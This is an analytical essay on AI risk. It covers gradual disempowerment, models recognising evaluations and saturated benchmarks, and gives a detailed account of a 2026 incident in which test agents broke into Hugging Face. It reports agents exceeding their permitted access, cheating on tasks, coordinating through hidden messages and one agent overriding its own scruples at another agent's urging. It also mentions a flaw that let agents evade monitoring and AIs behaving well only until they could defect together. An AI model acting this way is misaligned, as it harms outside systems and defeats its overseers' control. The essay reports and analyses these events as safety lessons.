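Christiano also describes a more abrupt danger. Some AI systems might behave well because this brings them influence, until a war or natural disaster gives many of them reason to stop at the same time. The smooth period would then end suddenly, even though no system had made a leap in ability.

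Jan Kulveit and colleagues make a related argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025) that does not require any AI to seek power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, soldiers, taxpayers and customers. If AI does the work, a government can raise most of its money from a few AI companies, and loses less by ignoring its citizens. Those companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which weakens citizens further. A company that kept people in charge out of principle would lose business to its rivals.

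Suppose people make all the important decisions today, and each year AI takes over 5 per cent of those that people still make. People would make 60 per cent of the decisions after ten years, 57 per cent after eleven, and 10 per cent after 45. Anyone could see the trend on a chart, but no single year would look alarming. People would fail to act on the trend, because nobody could gain much by acting alone.

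One objection is that people would still vote and own companies, could ask their own AI systems whether they were losing control, and would have decades to respond if the change were slow. This is a good objection as long as elections still decide what governments do. It is weaker for people who own very little, and voters might find it hard to reverse the change once public services and national defence depended on AI.

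### What can hide a smooth rise

Steady progress gives good warning only if people measure it properly. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in normal use. In "Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated" (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both tests and real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro rated a test as more likely to be a test than a sample of real use 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for a simple human baseline and 50 per cent for guessing. These results show that models could often recognise tests in 2025, but not how much this changed their behaviour.

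Tests can also become too easy. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, GPT-4 scored about 86 per cent in 2023 and o1 scored about 92 per cent in 2024. On Epoch's index, the two models are 16.5 points apart, or about two years of progress at the rate before reasoning models. In 2024, Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.5 per cent of MMLU questions contain errors, so o1 was near the highest score that a model could reach by answering correctly. Anyone who watched only this test would have thought progress was slowing when it was speeding up. METR's time horizons now have a similar problem, because METR has too few long tasks.

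Finally, a company can keep a system to itself. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the model mainly responsible for the July 2026 breach was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. People outside OpenAI learned of the model because it had broken into another company's computers. No customer had used it, and it would not have appeared in public rankings. Europe's reporting rules may not cover it either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

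Outside evaluators can reduce this problem, but not for every kind of progress. In October 2026 Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to that of its own employees. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that this access excludes Anthropic's model designs because of the risk of leaks. A missing component could well be a new design, so the exclusion matters more on the missing-gear view than on the others.

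A new design might also remove one of the best existing sources of warning, the written reasoning steps that developers can check for signs of bad intentions. Three safety researchers at OpenAI, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, warned the company about possible designs that would make AI more capable but harder to understand. OpenAI had fired all three by early October. The company says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies firing them for raising safety concerns. They dispute this and say the company never told them in writing what they had mishandled. OpenAI's research leaders have nonetheless agreed with them that keeping AI readable requires a commitment from the whole industry.

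### The Hugging Face breach

The July breach is a useful test of all three steps because OpenAI has published a detailed timeline. The company was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. It had switched off many of the safeguards it uses for customers, and it meant to keep the models off the internet and separate from one another.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
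| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| 5 July | Security staff respond to an outage caused by the agents, and testing later resumes |
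| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was behind it |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |

Clear signs appeared more than six weeks before the attack. The agents had already communicated with one another and reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions, the main things that later made the attack possible. OpenAI also found that this more complex kind of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Unauthorised communication had increased as training went on. Both findings fit the steady-dial view well.

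OpenAI only partly recognized the danger. The people who dealt with the July outage did not know how important the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of them in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on 27 June the staff on call let the evaluation continue even though they had traced the suspicious activity to the agents' improvised message board. This was a failure to respond, and OpenAI says it should have acted sooner on some of the early signs.

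Better monitoring would probably have helped. OpenAI already used AI to read the written reasoning of many of its models, but not in these evaluations. When it later ran its current monitoring system on the records, the system flagged the activity at a point more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had by then improved the system using what it learned from the incident, so this test may overstate how well the system would have worked in July.

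The agents' reasoning shows another way that awareness of a test can cause trouble. Most of them had already found the right answers by cheating, but they continued the attack partly because they had read about the test online and believed the grader would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so continuing did not improve their scores.

Some agents refused to take part, and one paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead. This slightly resembles what Soares predicts, since the agents' skills worked well in a situation nobody had planned but their scruples often failed. However, the problem developed over weeks, in view of people who could have stopped it, and the agents kept some of their scruples.

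### Did it work as a warning shot?

In AI safety, a "warning shot" is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows people a danger while there is still time to act. OpenAI used the term for the breach. In Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf calls the breach a wake-up call for the industry.

In August OpenAI paused one kind of training for models it planned to release and, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), moved resources to safety. It now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI had no such alarm with an agreed response on 27 June. METR and Redwood Research investigated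 the agents' behaviour and published their own report. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had broken into real systems during testing.

Public authorities became involved too. Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). One of its aims is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in July.

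The first argument against calling it a successful warning is that another incident followed in September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences. A research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after blocking internet access and using teams of agents to look for ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws. METR and Redwood Research found more, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this.

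OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The breach was therefore part of a much wider pattern, and OpenAI did not search its records properly until an attack on a well-known company prompted it to.

The accord is voluntary. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves. Yudkowsky's "law of continued failure" predicts this kind of weak response. He argued that a country careless enough to protect bank accounts with a nine-digit password will not suddenly become competent when someone steals a hundred million of those passwords.

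Some people also doubt that there was much danger to warn about. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were completing a task rather than trying to do harm, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought they had been fairly cautious. But agents that cause harm without meaning to are still dangerous to whoever owns the computers. OpenAI later found that its models could be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when the same test used ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. This is a good reason not to expect such attacks from the ordinary product, but it is much less reassuring about internal testing, where companies run their most capable models and may remove safeguards on purpose.

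The breach worked fairly well as a warning about one fault in one kind of system. OpenAI changed how it monitors its agents, and the later incident appears to have been smaller. It was less effective as a warning about AI in general, since experts still disagree about how close dangerous AI is, and companies resumed training more capable models within weeks. The steady-dial view gives some reason to expect further incidents to lead to further corrections. On the tipping-point view, a response that takes several months may soon be too slow, and the whole sequence from the first note in May to the resumption of training took almost five. If danger came from a new kind of AI, lessons about agents in test environments might not apply to it.

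In early December the government and the companies set dates for carrying out the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have independent board committees meet by the January date to review compliance. If they meet these dates, the minimum standards will be in place about eight months after an OpenAI team first saw its agents reach the internet.
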